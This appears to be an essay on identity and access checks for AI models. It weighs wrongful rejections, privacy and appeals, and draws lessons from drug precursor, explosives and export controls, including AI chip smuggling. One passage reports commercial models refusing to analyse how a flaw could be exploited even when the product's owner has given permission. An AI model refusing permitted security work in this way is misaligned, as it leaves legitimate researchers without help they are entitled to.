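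Reports on cash transactions above $10,000 require no such judgement and cost banks about $7 each on average. American financial institutions filed about 167 million of them in the ten financial years to 2023. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that investigators accessed only about 5.4% of these through the Treasury's search portal over the decade. In 2023 they accessed less than 3% of the decade's reports, even counting access through the agencies' own systems. If $7 was typical, the industry spent about $130 for each report that investigators accessed through the portal.

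Investigators use cash reports less than reports prompted by a bank's suspicion, at least 60% of which they had reviewed by late 2019. An unopened cash report may still be useful, because the FBI runs automated searches over all the reports. How much either kind contributes to convictions is unknown because agencies largely do not collect the data, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022).

Part of the excess comes from the $10,000 threshold, which the Treasury set in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. Adjusting it would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023, and GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. A fixed threshold on AI usage would likewise flag more ordinary customers each year if they kept using more tokens, without catching more attackers.

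### Ten attackers among a million applicants

Even an accurate check turns away many more honest people than attackers if attackers are rare. Suppose a million people apply for access to a model and ten are attackers. A check that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly rejects 1% of honest applicants would stop nine attackers and turn away about 10,000 honest people.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
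|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 9 | About 10,000 | About 10,009 |
| Admitted | 1 | About 989,990 | About 989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The check stops nine attackers and turns away about 10,000 legitimate users, or about 1,100 for each attacker stopped. A rejected applicant is almost certainly honest, so the provider would be wrong to treat a rejection as evidence of bad intent or to report the applicant to other companies as a suspect.

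Catching the tenth attacker as well would not reduce the 10,000 wrongful rejections. Cutting the wrongful rejection rate from 1% to 0.1% would prevent 9,000 of them, but a check that lenient might also miss more attackers.

Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents. If losing access costs each rejected legitimate user $1,000, the rejections cost $10 million in total, and the check is worthwhile if the average attacker it stops would have done more than about $1.1 million of damage. Someone trying to start an epidemic would do far more damage than that, while fraudulent emails usually do less.

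### Who fails the check

The 10,000 would not be a random sample, because a check that relies on employers, publications and official documents will tend to reject the same kinds of people. Every company that uses a similar check may reject them too.

**Small firms.** Compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks in GAO's sample and about 0.6% at the three largest. A stricter option that the European Commission considered would have required 498 more companies to secure their premises. The smaller ones would each have paid about €5,300 at the start and €2,800 a year afterwards, while a licence application costs them about €170 in staff time. Still, of the 42 small and medium-sized companies that answered the question, 22 thought the existing EU rules were good at avoiding unnecessary burdens and ten thought they were bad at it.

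**Independent researchers.** Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people with no institution and no role in advanced biological research to have their own access to tools that could design pandemic agents, and compare such access to working unsupervised with live pathogens. Excluding them is reasonable for the most dangerous biological tools, but less so for cybersecurity, where people often find serious flaws in their spare time. The Russian news report *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) described commercial models that may refuse to analyse how a flaw could be exploited even when the product's owner has given permission.

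Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported that security researchers were leaving restricted American models for open ones, some of them Chinese, which they can run on their own machines. The original provider loses honest customers and no longer has any record of what they do.

**People without accepted documents.** The American ammonium nitrate proposal assumed that every buyer and agent would have photo identification, and asked for public comment on this. The assumption was probably safe for American farmers, but it is less safe for a service with users worldwide, because hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity. Few of them are likely to apply for advanced AI tools, but other people have documents that an automated service does not recognise, or have their names spelled differently on different documents.

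**Applicants from some countries.** In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively barred non-US nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and security experts asked it to lift the ban (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). By November, Anthropic was describing the next version of Fable as generally available. An identity check can easily enforce such a rule, since a passport shows nationality. But nationality is a poor guide to intention, and the rule also shuts out defenders in allied countries.

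### Attaching a name to every question

An AI company's logs can show what a person was thinking about, whereas a register of chemical sales shows only that a named person bought a certain product. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that many people use AI models as a therapist or close friend, and that linking those conversations to a verified identity could harm these users in many ways. It adds that such conversations are unlikely to need a model's dangerous capabilities, which is a good reason to exclude them from any identity scheme.

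Professional users have secrets too. A vaccine company's questions may reveal unpublished research, and a security firm's may describe flaws that its clients have not yet fixed. A verified access tier keeps these users' records in one place, so anyone who stole them would learn who works on dangerous pathogens or vulnerable systems and what they had asked.

To limit this risk, Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools such as Clio, Anthropic's system for studying patterns of use while protecting individual users' privacy. Such tools help with routine analysis, but an audit trail is useful only if investigators can connect a request to a person. A separate company could hold the identity documents and give the AI provider only a code for each user. Investigators would then need a court order to match a code to a person. If each person always had the same code, the provider could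 still link that person's accounts. The arrangement would cost more, and the identity company would become a target for thieves.

Collecting less information also helps. The Department of Homeland Security preferred driving licence or passport numbers to Social Security numbers, partly because buyers would lose less privacy by sharing them. But it also considered recording how much each buyer bought and what for, which would have made the checks more useful but a leak more harmful.

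### Appeals, sponsors and narrower checks

An appeal lets a person correct a mistake in the first check. The American ammonium nitrate law required a way to appeal a refused registration. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and review times to whoever hosts the model. Wybitul suggests manual approval as an interim measure for people who cannot get the usual credentials.

Appeals can cost more than the original checks. If all 10,009 rejected applicants in the example appealed, and each case took the nine hours that officials spend on a precursor licence, the reviews would take about 90,000 hours and cost about €3.2 million. If reviewers corrected 95% of the wrongful rejections, about 500 legitimate users would still be shut out. If they also believed a third of the attackers, the share of regulators fooled in GAO's 2016 test, three of the nine attackers would gain access.

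Sponsorship passes the work of verification to an institution that may already know the applicant. Feldman and colleagues propose letting a university apply on behalf of a visiting scholar or an independent researcher, vet the project and take responsibility for supervising it. They consider one extra request a small burden for researchers who already need approval for grants and laboratory work. But a university gains little from sponsoring an outsider and risks its standing with the model's host, so a cautious one may refuse. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal as a further sign of risk, which could count against people who merely lack contacts.

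Checking only the users of the riskiest functions would reduce all of these burdens. Suppose 20,000 of the million applicants want a restricted function and all ten attackers are among them. The same check still stops nine attackers, but it wrongly rejects only about 200 people instead of 10,000, and the other 980,000 applicants can use the model without showing a passport.

A narrow duty can be much cheaper than a broad one, according to the European Commission's figures. Special licences for the 105 companies that handle designer precursors would cost about €22,000 in staff time altogether. Having 1,200 companies examine 120 newly listed substances, at an hour and a half per substance, would cost €7.7 million, or about €6,400 per company.

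AI companies already follow this approach in their security programmes and have been admitting more people. In October 2026, Anthropic widened access to models with reduced safeguards for vetted security teams, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). This helps teams that can pass the vetting more than it helps someone working alone.

A narrow check also depends on finding a function that attackers need and most other people do not. Greenblatt noted that this is easier in biology than in hacking. A check that covered every programmer would bring back most of the 10,000 wrongful rejections.

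## What drug precursor controls achieved

The burden on honest customers is easier to justify if the controls prevent harm. The best evidence comes from drug precursor controls, because researchers can compare drug market records from before and after a new rule. Police record the price and purity of drugs they buy undercover, employers test their workers for drugs, and hospitals record which patients have taken them.

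These records measure different things. A control may reduce the number of small illegal laboratories, which can catch fire and leave toxic waste. It may reduce the supply of the drug, which should raise its price or lower its purity. Or it may reduce harm to users, such as overdoses and hospital admissions. American limits on cold medicine shut down many laboratories, but there is much less evidence that they reduced supply or harm, so a government that counted only laboratories could greatly overestimate its success.

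### The 1995 closure of two suppliers

In May 1995, the DEA closed two American companies that may have supplied more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the country. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied what happened next. The recovery times in the table come from a review of the research by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*

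| Measure | Change after the closures | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | About 18 months |
| Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines | Fell by 50% | About 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | About 18 months |
| Felony arrests for methamphetamine | Fell by 50% | About 18 months |
| Methamphetamine use among people arrested | Fell by 55% | No figure |
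| Property and violent crime | No substantial fall | None needed |

The closures therefore reduced supply and harm, but did not reduce the thefts and assaults that people often blame on the drug. Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, so it is unlikely that hospitals had just begun to record drug use differently.

Even a temporary effect can be worth having. If admissions fell by half at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the closures prevented four and a half months' worth of normal admissions.

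It is less certain that the closures caused the whole reduction in harm. A federal law that tightened controls on ephedrine, another methamphetamine precursor, took effect in August 1995, about three months after the closures. A team led by James Cunningham attributed a 48% fall in California's hospital admissions and a 51% fall in arrests to that law. Dobkin and Nicosia attributed very similar falls to the closures. In *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, a critical review of twelve studies by Cunningham's team, Giommoni (2024) notes that earlier critics had raised this problem of measures introduced close together. There is strong evidence that a sudden shortage reduced harm, but weaker evidence about what caused the shortage.

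### Limits on cold medicine

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine or ephedrine, and federal limits followed in 2006. Because the states acted in different months, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare states that already had a law with states that did not. The comparison adjusted for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes in each month. The second adjustment matters because the number of methamphetamine laboratories had begun to fall nationwide before most of the laws took effect.

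The laws reduced the number of laboratories that police discovered by 36%, from an average of about 14 per state each month to about nine. The number that could make less than two ounces at a time fell by 32%, and the number that could make two to eight ounces fell by 54%. The number of larger laboratories fell by an estimated 22%, which could be due to chance. Dobkin and colleagues calculated that production capacity within a state fell by about 26%, or 17% without the uncertain results for larger laboratories.

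Supply and consumption hardly changed. The average price of $49 a gram rose or fell by less than $3, depending on the method of calculation, and purity rose slightly if at all. The share of workers testing positive did not change, and that estimate was precise enough to make a change of more than a tenth unlikely. Hospital tests and arrests also showed no clear effect, though those estimates were less precise.

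The laboratory figure counts only the laboratories that police discovered. Some police departments visited people whose names kept appearing in shops' log books, so police may have found a larger share of laboratories than before. If so, the true fall was greater than 36%.

Restrictions by retail chains could also have hidden an effect of the laws on consumption. Several large chains, including Walmart and CVS, planned to apply restrictions in all their shops around August 2005, which would have made states with and without a law more alike. Dobkin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the 22 states that had acted earlier, and again found fewer laboratories but no significant change in purity, consumption or arrests.

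A simpler explanation is that the laboratories affected had produced too little of the drug to affect the total supply much. The DEA estimated that laboratories able to make less than ten pounds supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. A 26% cut in that part of the supply would remove about 9% of the total, which importers could replace fairly easily. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount seized at the southwestern border rose by 19%, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35%. Seizures also depend on how hard the police look, but both figures are consistent with production moving to Mexico.

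Freylejer and Orr (2023), whose results Giommoni and colleagues report, reach a different conclusion about the price of methamphetamine. They estimated that the state laws raised it by 30% to 35% near the Mexican border and by 40% to 55% in the areas farthest away. By their calculation, the laws more than doubled the cost of making the drug in the United States. The imported share then rose from about 60% to between 75% and 85% near the border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the most distant areas. This switch to imports offset 62% to 83% of the price increase that would otherwise have occurred.

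A rise of at least 30% is hard to reconcile with a change of no more than about 6%. But both studies give imports as the reason a large disruption to American producers affected American users so much less.

### Electronic tracking and prescriptions

The fall in the number of laboratories did not last everywhere. GAO found that "lab incidents", a count that includes dump sites and abandoned equipment as well as working laboratories, declined through 2007 and then rose again. Producers had changed how they obtained pseudoephedrine, mainly by organising groups of buyers, and had adopted a production method suited to very small batches.

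Many states responded with electronic tracking, while Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 made pseudoephedrine (PSE) medicines prescription-only. Drug Store News' *GAO issues report on the impact PSE sales restrictions have* (2013) reports GAO's finding that tracking helped to enforce the limits but had not reduced lab incidents. Prescription-only sale appeared to have contributed to a reduction in incidents, with limited effects on the healthcare system and unclear effects on consumers.

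The difference makes sense, because an organiser of group buying would have to persuade doctors as well as recruit buyers. The prescription requirement also applies to everyone with a blocked nose, unless another medicine works for them.

Nearly all the good evidence for the prescription rule comes from Mississippi. Two studies in Giommoni and colleagues' review found that it reduced laboratory seizures there by 50% and 77%. Oregon's rule had no measurable effect, probably because the state had few laboratories left by then. Oregon's stricter rules for shops, introduced in 2005, had already reduced laboratory seizures by 47%. The price of methamphetamine in Mississippi did not change after the rule, so the rule removed many laboratories without making the drug noticeably scarcer.

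### Production in Mexico and new methods

American methamphetamine producers had been adapting to controls since the late 1980s. The first federal law covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in finished products. As Congress controlled more of those products, producers switched to those still exempt. Dobkin and colleagues describe producers' use of ordinary cold medicine as a result of this process, so the pharmacy limits were partly a response to a problem that earlier laws had helped create.

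Mexico began restricting pseudoephedrine imports in November 2005, after finding that they exceeded what legal manufacturers needed. In March 2007, the authorities acted against a pharmaceutical company they suspected of importing the drug illegally, and seized more than $200 million in cash. Mexico banned nearly all use of pseudoephedrine and ephedrine in 2008.

The action against one company had by far the largest measured effect. In the studies Giommoni reviewed, admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 48% in Texas and 56% in Mexico, and the number of Americans who had used the drug in the past year fell by 35%. After the ban, whose terms were much stricter, treatment admissions fell by 15% in Mexico and American figures barely changed. The ban may have come too late to do much, since the earlier measures had already cut the supply and given producers a reason to look for other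 chemicals.

Producers found other ways to make methamphetamine, but at first the product was often weaker. After the import restrictions of 2005, the share of American samples containing the most potent form fell by about 40%. Surveys showed no fall in the number of users, but treatment admissions dropped by 11% in Texas and 12% in Mexico. Giommoni suggests that the controls may have reduced the harm done by each dose. Users may therefore be somewhat safer even if they buy as much as before.

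This advantage did not last either. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites DEA figures showing that the price per pure gram of methamphetamine fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, while purity rose from 56% to 92%. US production fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015, and Mexico became the main supplier. According to *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, the share of Americans aged 12 and over who had used methamphetamine in the past year rose by 195% between 2010 and 2018.

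These trends do not show that the controls made matters worse, since many other things affect how many people take a drug. The price comparison probably exaggerates the long-term fall because it starts in 2007, just after the action in Mexico had disrupted the supply. Still, by 2015 the United States had far fewer small methamphetamine laboratories, but the drug was cheaper and purer.

### What the two reviews count as success

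*A systematic review of methamphetamine precursor regulations* (McKetin, Sutherland, Bright and colleagues, 2011) found ten studies good enough to include. These covered 15 measures, all in North America. Seven reduced some indicator of supply or use, by 12% to 77%. Two of the largest effects followed the closure of companies that diverted precursors. The review found no sign that users had switched to other drugs. Where a measure failed, producers had usually found another source of precursors, or dealers had imported the finished drug.

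The 2025 review by Giommoni and colleagues also covers heroin and cocaine, and studies from Australia and the Czech Republic. It includes 26 studies of 37 measures and classes 14 of the measures as effective.

| Type of measure | Number studied | Number effective |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Controls on retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Closures of companies | 2 | 2 |

The total of 14 combines different kinds of success. Four of the effective measures were American state rules on cold medicine. For three of them, the only measured improvement was a fall in the number of laboratories, and for the fourth, the studies found conflicting results on price. The total also counts the 1995 closures and that year's law as two successes, although they may share a single effect.

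Seven of the 26 studies carried a high risk that some other event had influenced the results. The most doubtful case is probably a 2006 American rule on a chemical used to process cocaine. Cunningham's team found that the price of cocaine in the United States doubled and that the number of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with effects lasting years. Giommoni points out that cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to an American street, so an immediate effect is hard to explain. Colombia had also changed its strategy in 2006 to focus on laboratories and trafficking, and cocaine seizures rose by 60% over the next three years.

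Giommoni is more confident about the American methamphetamine laws of the 1990s, partly because Dobkin and Nicosia found similar effects independently. An earlier federal law that took effect in 1989 required wholesalers to keep records that the police could inspect. Hospital admissions linked to methamphetamine then fell by 35% in California, and purity fell by 17 percentage points across most of the country. Purity began to recover after three years, and within five it was back above 80% of its earlier level. Recovery took much longer than the 18 months it took after the 1995 closures, so controls other than sudden closures can also work.

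### Designer precursors and the 60% estimate

In Europe, producers of synthetic drugs have adapted to controls by buying designer precursors that are not yet on the legal lists and converting them into the listed chemicals. The European Commission notes that this extra step creates more chemical waste, on top of the 20 to 30 kilograms that producers already leave behind for every kilogram of amphetamine. Controls can therefore increase the pollution from each laboratory.

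When the EU lists a designer precursor, seizures of it usually fall sharply. Authorities seized 57 tonnes of one chemical in the seven years it circulated before the EU listed it, and 62 kilograms in the three years after. For a second chemical, the figures were 44 tonnes and 50 kilograms. But authorities still find another precursor that the EU listed in 2013, because smugglers mislabel it.

A sharp fall in one chemical is weak evidence that controls work if producers have switched to another. The Commission therefore also looked at precursors for amphetamine and methamphetamine together, after the EU had listed several at once in 2020. Seizures fell from around ten tonnes a quarter to two by 2022. From this, the Commission estimated that the controls had made the trade 60% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

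A fall from ten tonnes to two is 80%, not 60%. If two tonnes is 60% below the level expected without the controls, that level must have been five tonnes, so seizures would have halved anyway. The Commission does not explain in its account of its methods how it arrived at that baseline.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, objected to a draft in June 2025. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2025) gave the draft a verdict of "positive with reservations". The board found that the draft did not adequately present the evidence and methods behind its estimates of social impact, and asked for a detailed explanation of the 60%. It also asked how the Commission could judge whether the new rules were proportionate when their effects on health and crime were unclear.

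The European Commission rewrote the section and added caveats, but kept the number. In the final version, it accepts that seizures are not directly correlated with the underlying illegal trade and that the benefits of listing a chemical are often temporary. It also accepts that, apart from a few cases such as the early American laws, studies have found little evidence that precursor controls have large effects on the price or purity of drugs.

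Listing a chemical should make it easier for customs officers to seize, so the large fall in seizures afterwards still suggests that less of it was arriving. But the 60% figure measures the trade in precursors, not the effect on drug supply or users. Producers who had a stockpile or found an unlisted chemical that nobody was yet seizing could have made as much of the drug as before.

The EU has proposed listing whole families of chemicals to stop traffickers from switching to unlisted ones. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico and China already control families or derivatives of some precursors. The EU would list families where it can define them clearly and continue to list other chemicals one by one.

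The Commission's estimates suggest that much of the benefit would have to come from controlling chemicals by family. Listing a chemical currently takes 10 to 17 months. The Commission expects that cutting a month from the scrutiny period would reduce the illegal trade by 1% to 3%, and that an urgent procedure would reduce it by about 3%. A rule covering a whole family could apply to a chemical before anyone had started to make it.

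The same breadth makes the rule harder for honest companies to apply. The Commission found that checking whether a newly listed substance is in a company's catalogue takes one or two hours if the law gives its registry number, but 7 to 12 hours with another identification method it tested. If all 120 substances took that long, checking them would cost about €36 million to €62 million instead of €7.7 million. The EU's drugs agency plans a library of substances that should shorten the checks. None of the 37 measures in Giommoni and colleagues' review was a family-wide control, so there is no comparable estimate of how well the approach works.

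### Why some controls worked for a time

The two company closures had the clearest effects on users, and both disrupted a supply that depended heavily on very few sellers. Making ephedrine or pseudoephedrine takes a complex industrial process, as Dobkin and colleagues point out, so the supply that reaches illegal laboratories can originate in only a few places. Thousands of pharmacies sell the tablets, so a buyer refused by one can try another. A producer who has lost a supplier of tonnes can't replace it that way.

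The closures were also sudden. Producers had little chance to build up stocks or find another source, whereas the limits on cold medicine took effect state by state over more than two years. But sudden changes are also easier to measure. If a control reduced supply by the same amount over five years, researchers would have trouble separating its effect from those of everything else that changed, so the studies may underestimate gradual controls.

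Shortages caused by precursor controls lasted only until producers found a substitute, and the availability of substitutes may matter more than how strict a rule is. In October 1996, the United States extended its controls to some combination medicines that large producers hardly used, and neither methamphetamine-related hospital admissions nor the drug's purity changed. A year later, it extended them to pseudoephedrine products, which producers did use. Admissions fell by 53% in California and 77% in Nevada, but began to rise again after about a year.

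## What explosives and export controls achieved

Researchers could judge the American limits on cold medicine by looking at thousands of drug prices, workplace tests and hospital records. Bombings and illegal weapons programmes are much rarer, so controls on explosives precursors and dual-use exports are harder to evaluate. There is fairly good evidence that these controls help police find plotters and smugglers, but much less evidence that they stop those people from getting the goods.

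### Few attacks and incomplete records

Suppose a country suffers four bombings a year with homemade explosives, and a new control prevents one of them a year. If attacks otherwise happened at a steady rate, researchers would need about 55 years of records from before the control and another 55 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual statistical test. If the control prevented half of the bombings, they would still need about 12 years of records on each side, and terrorist groups and their methods change much faster than that.

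Some records are also secret. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018), which evaluates the EU's first rules on explosives precursors, gives no details of individual incidents because such details could expose weaknesses or harm investigations. Even a foiled plot that becomes public can be hard to classify, since police may arrest someone before it is clear what that person would have done.

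Governments often introduce controls just after an attack, which makes before-and-after comparisons misleading. If a law follows an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better with or without it. The National Academies committee warned against "action bias", the urge to do something quickly during and after crises, and wanted governments to prepare their options beforehand.

In the EU, a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading in the other direction, because it makes the rules look harmful. The first restrictions applied from September 2014, and the attacks in Paris and Brussels followed in 2015 and 2016, but the rules are very unlikely to have made matters worse.

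### What the EU's first restrictions changed

The 2014 rules limited the public's access to the stronger precursors and required sellers to report suspicious transactions. The European Commission evaluated them up to February 2018.

| What the Commission examined | What it found | Main weakness as evidence of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Availability to the public | 12 national authorities, about 70% of those that sent assessments, saw a tangible fall | Officials were judging rules that they enforced |
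| Industrial production | The value of hydrogen peroxide sold by manufacturers rose by 24% | Most of it goes to industry, which the restrictions did not cover |
| Police cases involving precursors | Some countries reported a significant fall | The Commission gives no figures |
| Attacks using precursors, and deaths from explosives | Both rose significantly after 2013 | Many other things affect terrorism |

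Restricted products probably did become less available. Some shops stopped selling them even in countries where customers could have got licences, and authorities across the EU had granted fewer than 500 licences. This seems to have cost businesses little, since those in the supply chain reported no significant losses. Some hobbyists had to look for other products, at some expense. In a public consultation, between 18% and 45% of respondents, depending on the chemical, thought it had no effective unrestricted substitute.

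The National Academies committee similarly reported that the European controls had reduced the amount of precursors on the market and made it easier for authorities to investigate suspicious incidents, with some adverse effects on industry and users. But it called this evidence "preliminary" and wanted a more rigorous analysis before the United States adopted anything similar.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The European Commission's contractor sent a survey to 273 businesses and got 24 answers, few of them from retailers, which had some of the hardest duties under the rules. Several countries had only recently put the rules into practice. The Commission therefore looked mainly for signs that the regulation had "contributed" to a result. That approach is reasonable when data are scarce, but it cannot show how many attacks would have happened without the regulation.

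Making precursors harder to buy prevents an attack only if the attacker is among the people who can no longer buy them. In several cases, investigators found that terrorists had acquired regulated precursors legally, or at least without stealing them. Some had bought restricted chemicals by falsely claiming to be professional users. Sellers often did not check such claims. In a consultation, 24% of respondents said a physical shop had asked them to show a professional purpose, and 15% said an online seller had.

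The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018), which accompanied its proposal for stricter rules, concluded that the existing controls had "proven to be insufficient to prevent" people from making explosives illegally. It was especially critical of registration, which let people buy without a licence if they showed identification, stated the intended use and signed a register. It said that this did not deter criminals. It also reported that criminals sought precursors in countries with looser rules and from online sellers, some of which did not apply the rules at all.

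The regulation that followed in 2019 abolished registration and introduced the check on business customers. It is too early to say whether this worked better. The European Commission's examples of recent attacks with homemade explosives end with one in Lyon in May 2019, and most of the new rules took effect only in February 2021. An absence of such attacks after that date would be consistent with success, but it could also be explained by the Islamic State group's loss of territory and by many attackers' use of knives and vehicles.

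The EU's evaluation may eventually provide better evidence. In the *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), part of its internal security strategy, the European Commission promised to propose a revision of the regulation in 2026. In its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026, it said the review was still under way, and it does not seem to have published the evaluation since. EU countries have been collecting data under a common monitoring programme the Commission adopted in 2020, so the new evaluation should at least have more figures than the last one.

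### Displacement in Northern Ireland

The Provisional IRA's campaign shows how bombers respond to controls over decades. In the early 1970s, the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted several chemicals the group was using and limited farmers to a diluted form of one fertiliser. The group adapted to what it could still get, and in the 1990s its homemade bombs did hundreds of millions of pounds of damage in London and Manchester.

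The National Academies committee noted that the authorities dealt with chemicals one at a time. Each new restriction therefore gave the group a specific problem, which it had the people, money and time to solve.

This is good evidence that controls on single chemicals did not stop a large and experienced organisation, but weaker evidence that they achieved nothing. Bombers who have to do more work to prepare their materials need more people and premises, which gives informers and police more chances to notice them. Nobody knows how many bombs the IRA would have made if suitable ingredients had stayed easy to buy. A restriction that only inconveniences a large organisation could also stop a lone beginner, who would find it much harder to adapt.

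### Reports from shops

Individual cases provide more specific evidence about the duty to report suspicious sales. The European Commission says that reports from businesses helped to thwart several attacks, though it names only one. In 2015 a German shop reported a suspicious purchase of precursors by a buyer who turned out to have given a false identity. Police then arrested a couple near Frankfurt, shortly before a cycling race that officers feared was the target.

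The case shows that such a report can be valuable and that foiled attacks are hard to count. Police found a bomb in the couple's home, so the shop's suspicion was justified. The Commission still counts the case as a thwarted attack on the race, although the court that convicted the husband in 2016 did not find it proved that he had been planning an attack.

Figures on reporting are incomplete. One European country of five million people recorded almost 150 reports of suspicious transactions, thefts and disappearances after the regulation came into force, or very roughly 30 to 45 a year. Most of these reports came from national authorities and the police, although the law relied on businesses to report. Other countries had very different rates, and some businesses hardly knew they had to report anything.

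Reporting increased overall, which the Commission attributes partly to greater awareness among sellers. But the increase could also mean that more people are trying to buy precursors for bombs, or that nervous shop assistants are reporting more innocent customers. To tell these explanations apart, authorities would have to publish how many reports led to an investigation and how many investigations found a real threat.

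### The Aldawsari case in Texas

An American case from 2011 is better documented. Two companies separately raised the alarm about Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old student in Texas who had ordered phenol, a toxic chemical with many ordinary uses, through a supplier's website. According to FreightWaves' *Con-way Freight helps FBI arrest terror suspect*, he phoned a freight company's terminal in Lubbock on 30 January and asked the staff to hold an incoming package for him to collect. The call made them suspicious, so the company returned the package to the supplier and called the local police.

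The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Resident Arrested on Charge of Attempted Use of Weapon* describes what prosecutors alleged happened next. Aldawsari falsely claimed a link to a university and told the supplier that he needed the phenol for private research off campus. When the supplier asked more questions, Aldawsari became frustrated and cancelled the order. On 1 February the supplier reported him to the FBI. Agents monitored his communications, searched his flat twice and found chemicals, equipment and a journal about his plans. They arrested him later that month. Security Magazine's *See Something, Say Something Works in Texas Terror Conviction* (2012) reported that a federal jury convicted him in June 2012.

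Nothing in these accounts suggests that a quantity threshold played a part. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the freight company said the shipment matched profiles in its security procedures and the apparent use was "not consistent with known commercial application of the product". So its staff were judging the purpose of the order, although nobody had asked Aldawsari to declare one to them. The delivery arrangement was also odd. Since 1996, the American government's published list of warning signs for exporters had included a freight company as the final destination.

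Aldawsari's declared purpose mattered later, when he had to explain himself to the supplier. A university researcher would normally have chemicals delivered to a laboratory, so the supplier had reason to question his story. If he had only had to fill in an "intended use" box on a form, writing "research" might have been enough. Staff at two companies exposed him by using their judgement, and in at least one of the companies they had written guidance on what to look for.

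Two months earlier, in December 2010, Aldawsari had bought two other ingredients without anyone stopping him, either because the same kind of judgement failed or because nobody exercised it. The phenol supplier also accepted his order at first and dispatched it, so the plan might have gone further if he had given a more convincing delivery address.

Sellers and carriers can recognise warning signs more easily if somebody has told them what to look for. Just after the arrest, Good Morning America reported that FBI headquarters had told its field offices to contact local businesses again to make sure they were still alert. Such visits cost far less than licensing every buyer. Nobody knows how often they lead to a useful report, or how often a seller serves a bomber without noticing, unless an attack later reveals it. Breivik's supplier, for example, had seen nothing unusual in his farm's fertiliser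 order that year.

### Exports and the promise of an end user

Governments have more complete records for exports than for purchases in shops, because an exporter usually has to apply before the goods leave. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) shows that EU countries authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion in 2024 and refused 487 transactions because the buyer might use the goods in ways that threatened security. China was the largest destination, with 25% of the value.

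The refusals show that officials do not always accept what buyers promise. They do not show how many of the 487 buyers would have misused the goods, or how many later got something similar elsewhere. They also do not show whether the buyers whom officials believed kept their promises. Finding that out requires checking what happened to the goods after delivery.

American officials do this through end-use checks, in which they visit foreign buyers to see whether they exist and still have the goods. BIS, the export licensing agency, carries out more than 1,000 checks in a typical year, on goods ranging from machine tools to chips. In 2025 the think tank CNAS reported that BIS had one officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia, a region many smuggled AI chips were passing through.

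A failure rate from these checks could easily mislead, because officers usually visit buyers they already suspect. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 buyers pass their goods on illegally. If officers visit the 40 most suspicious buyers and find that ten have done so, the failure rate is 25%, five times the true rate of diversion, and the checks miss the other 40 dishonest buyers. A low failure rate could be equally misleading if officers had time to visit only companies that were easy to reach.

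In China, officers also need the government's cooperation to check buyers. Since October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on a list of companies it cannot verify. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to a list of companies that generally need a licence to buy American technology. A buyer can therefore face restrictions if nobody can confirm its promise, a stronger rule than most chemical sellers apply.

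### Smuggled AI chips

End-use promises are unusually hard to rely on for advanced AI chips. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, are small enough to move easily, and are worth more in China because American law restricts their sale there. Until recently, a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore could generally get them without a licence, provided they were not meant for China.

CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Even 10,000 chips would mean that many buyers or resellers had broken their promises. If the true number was several hundred thousand, the controls failed to stop large-scale smuggling, though Chinese companies would still have had to pay more for chips and do without the manufacturer's normal support.

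American prosecutors have since described several of the schemes in detail. The figures in the table below come from their announcements. Only the Texas case had ended in a guilty plea when prosecutors announced it.

| Case | What prosecutors described | The false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 Nvidia chips reached China, and agents stopped two later shipments | The buyer was registered as a property company |
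| Texas, December 2025 | A company exported, or tried to export, chips worth at least $160 million | Shipping papers misdescribed the goods and their destination |
| New York, March 2026 | Servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025 | A company in South-East Asia posed as the final user |

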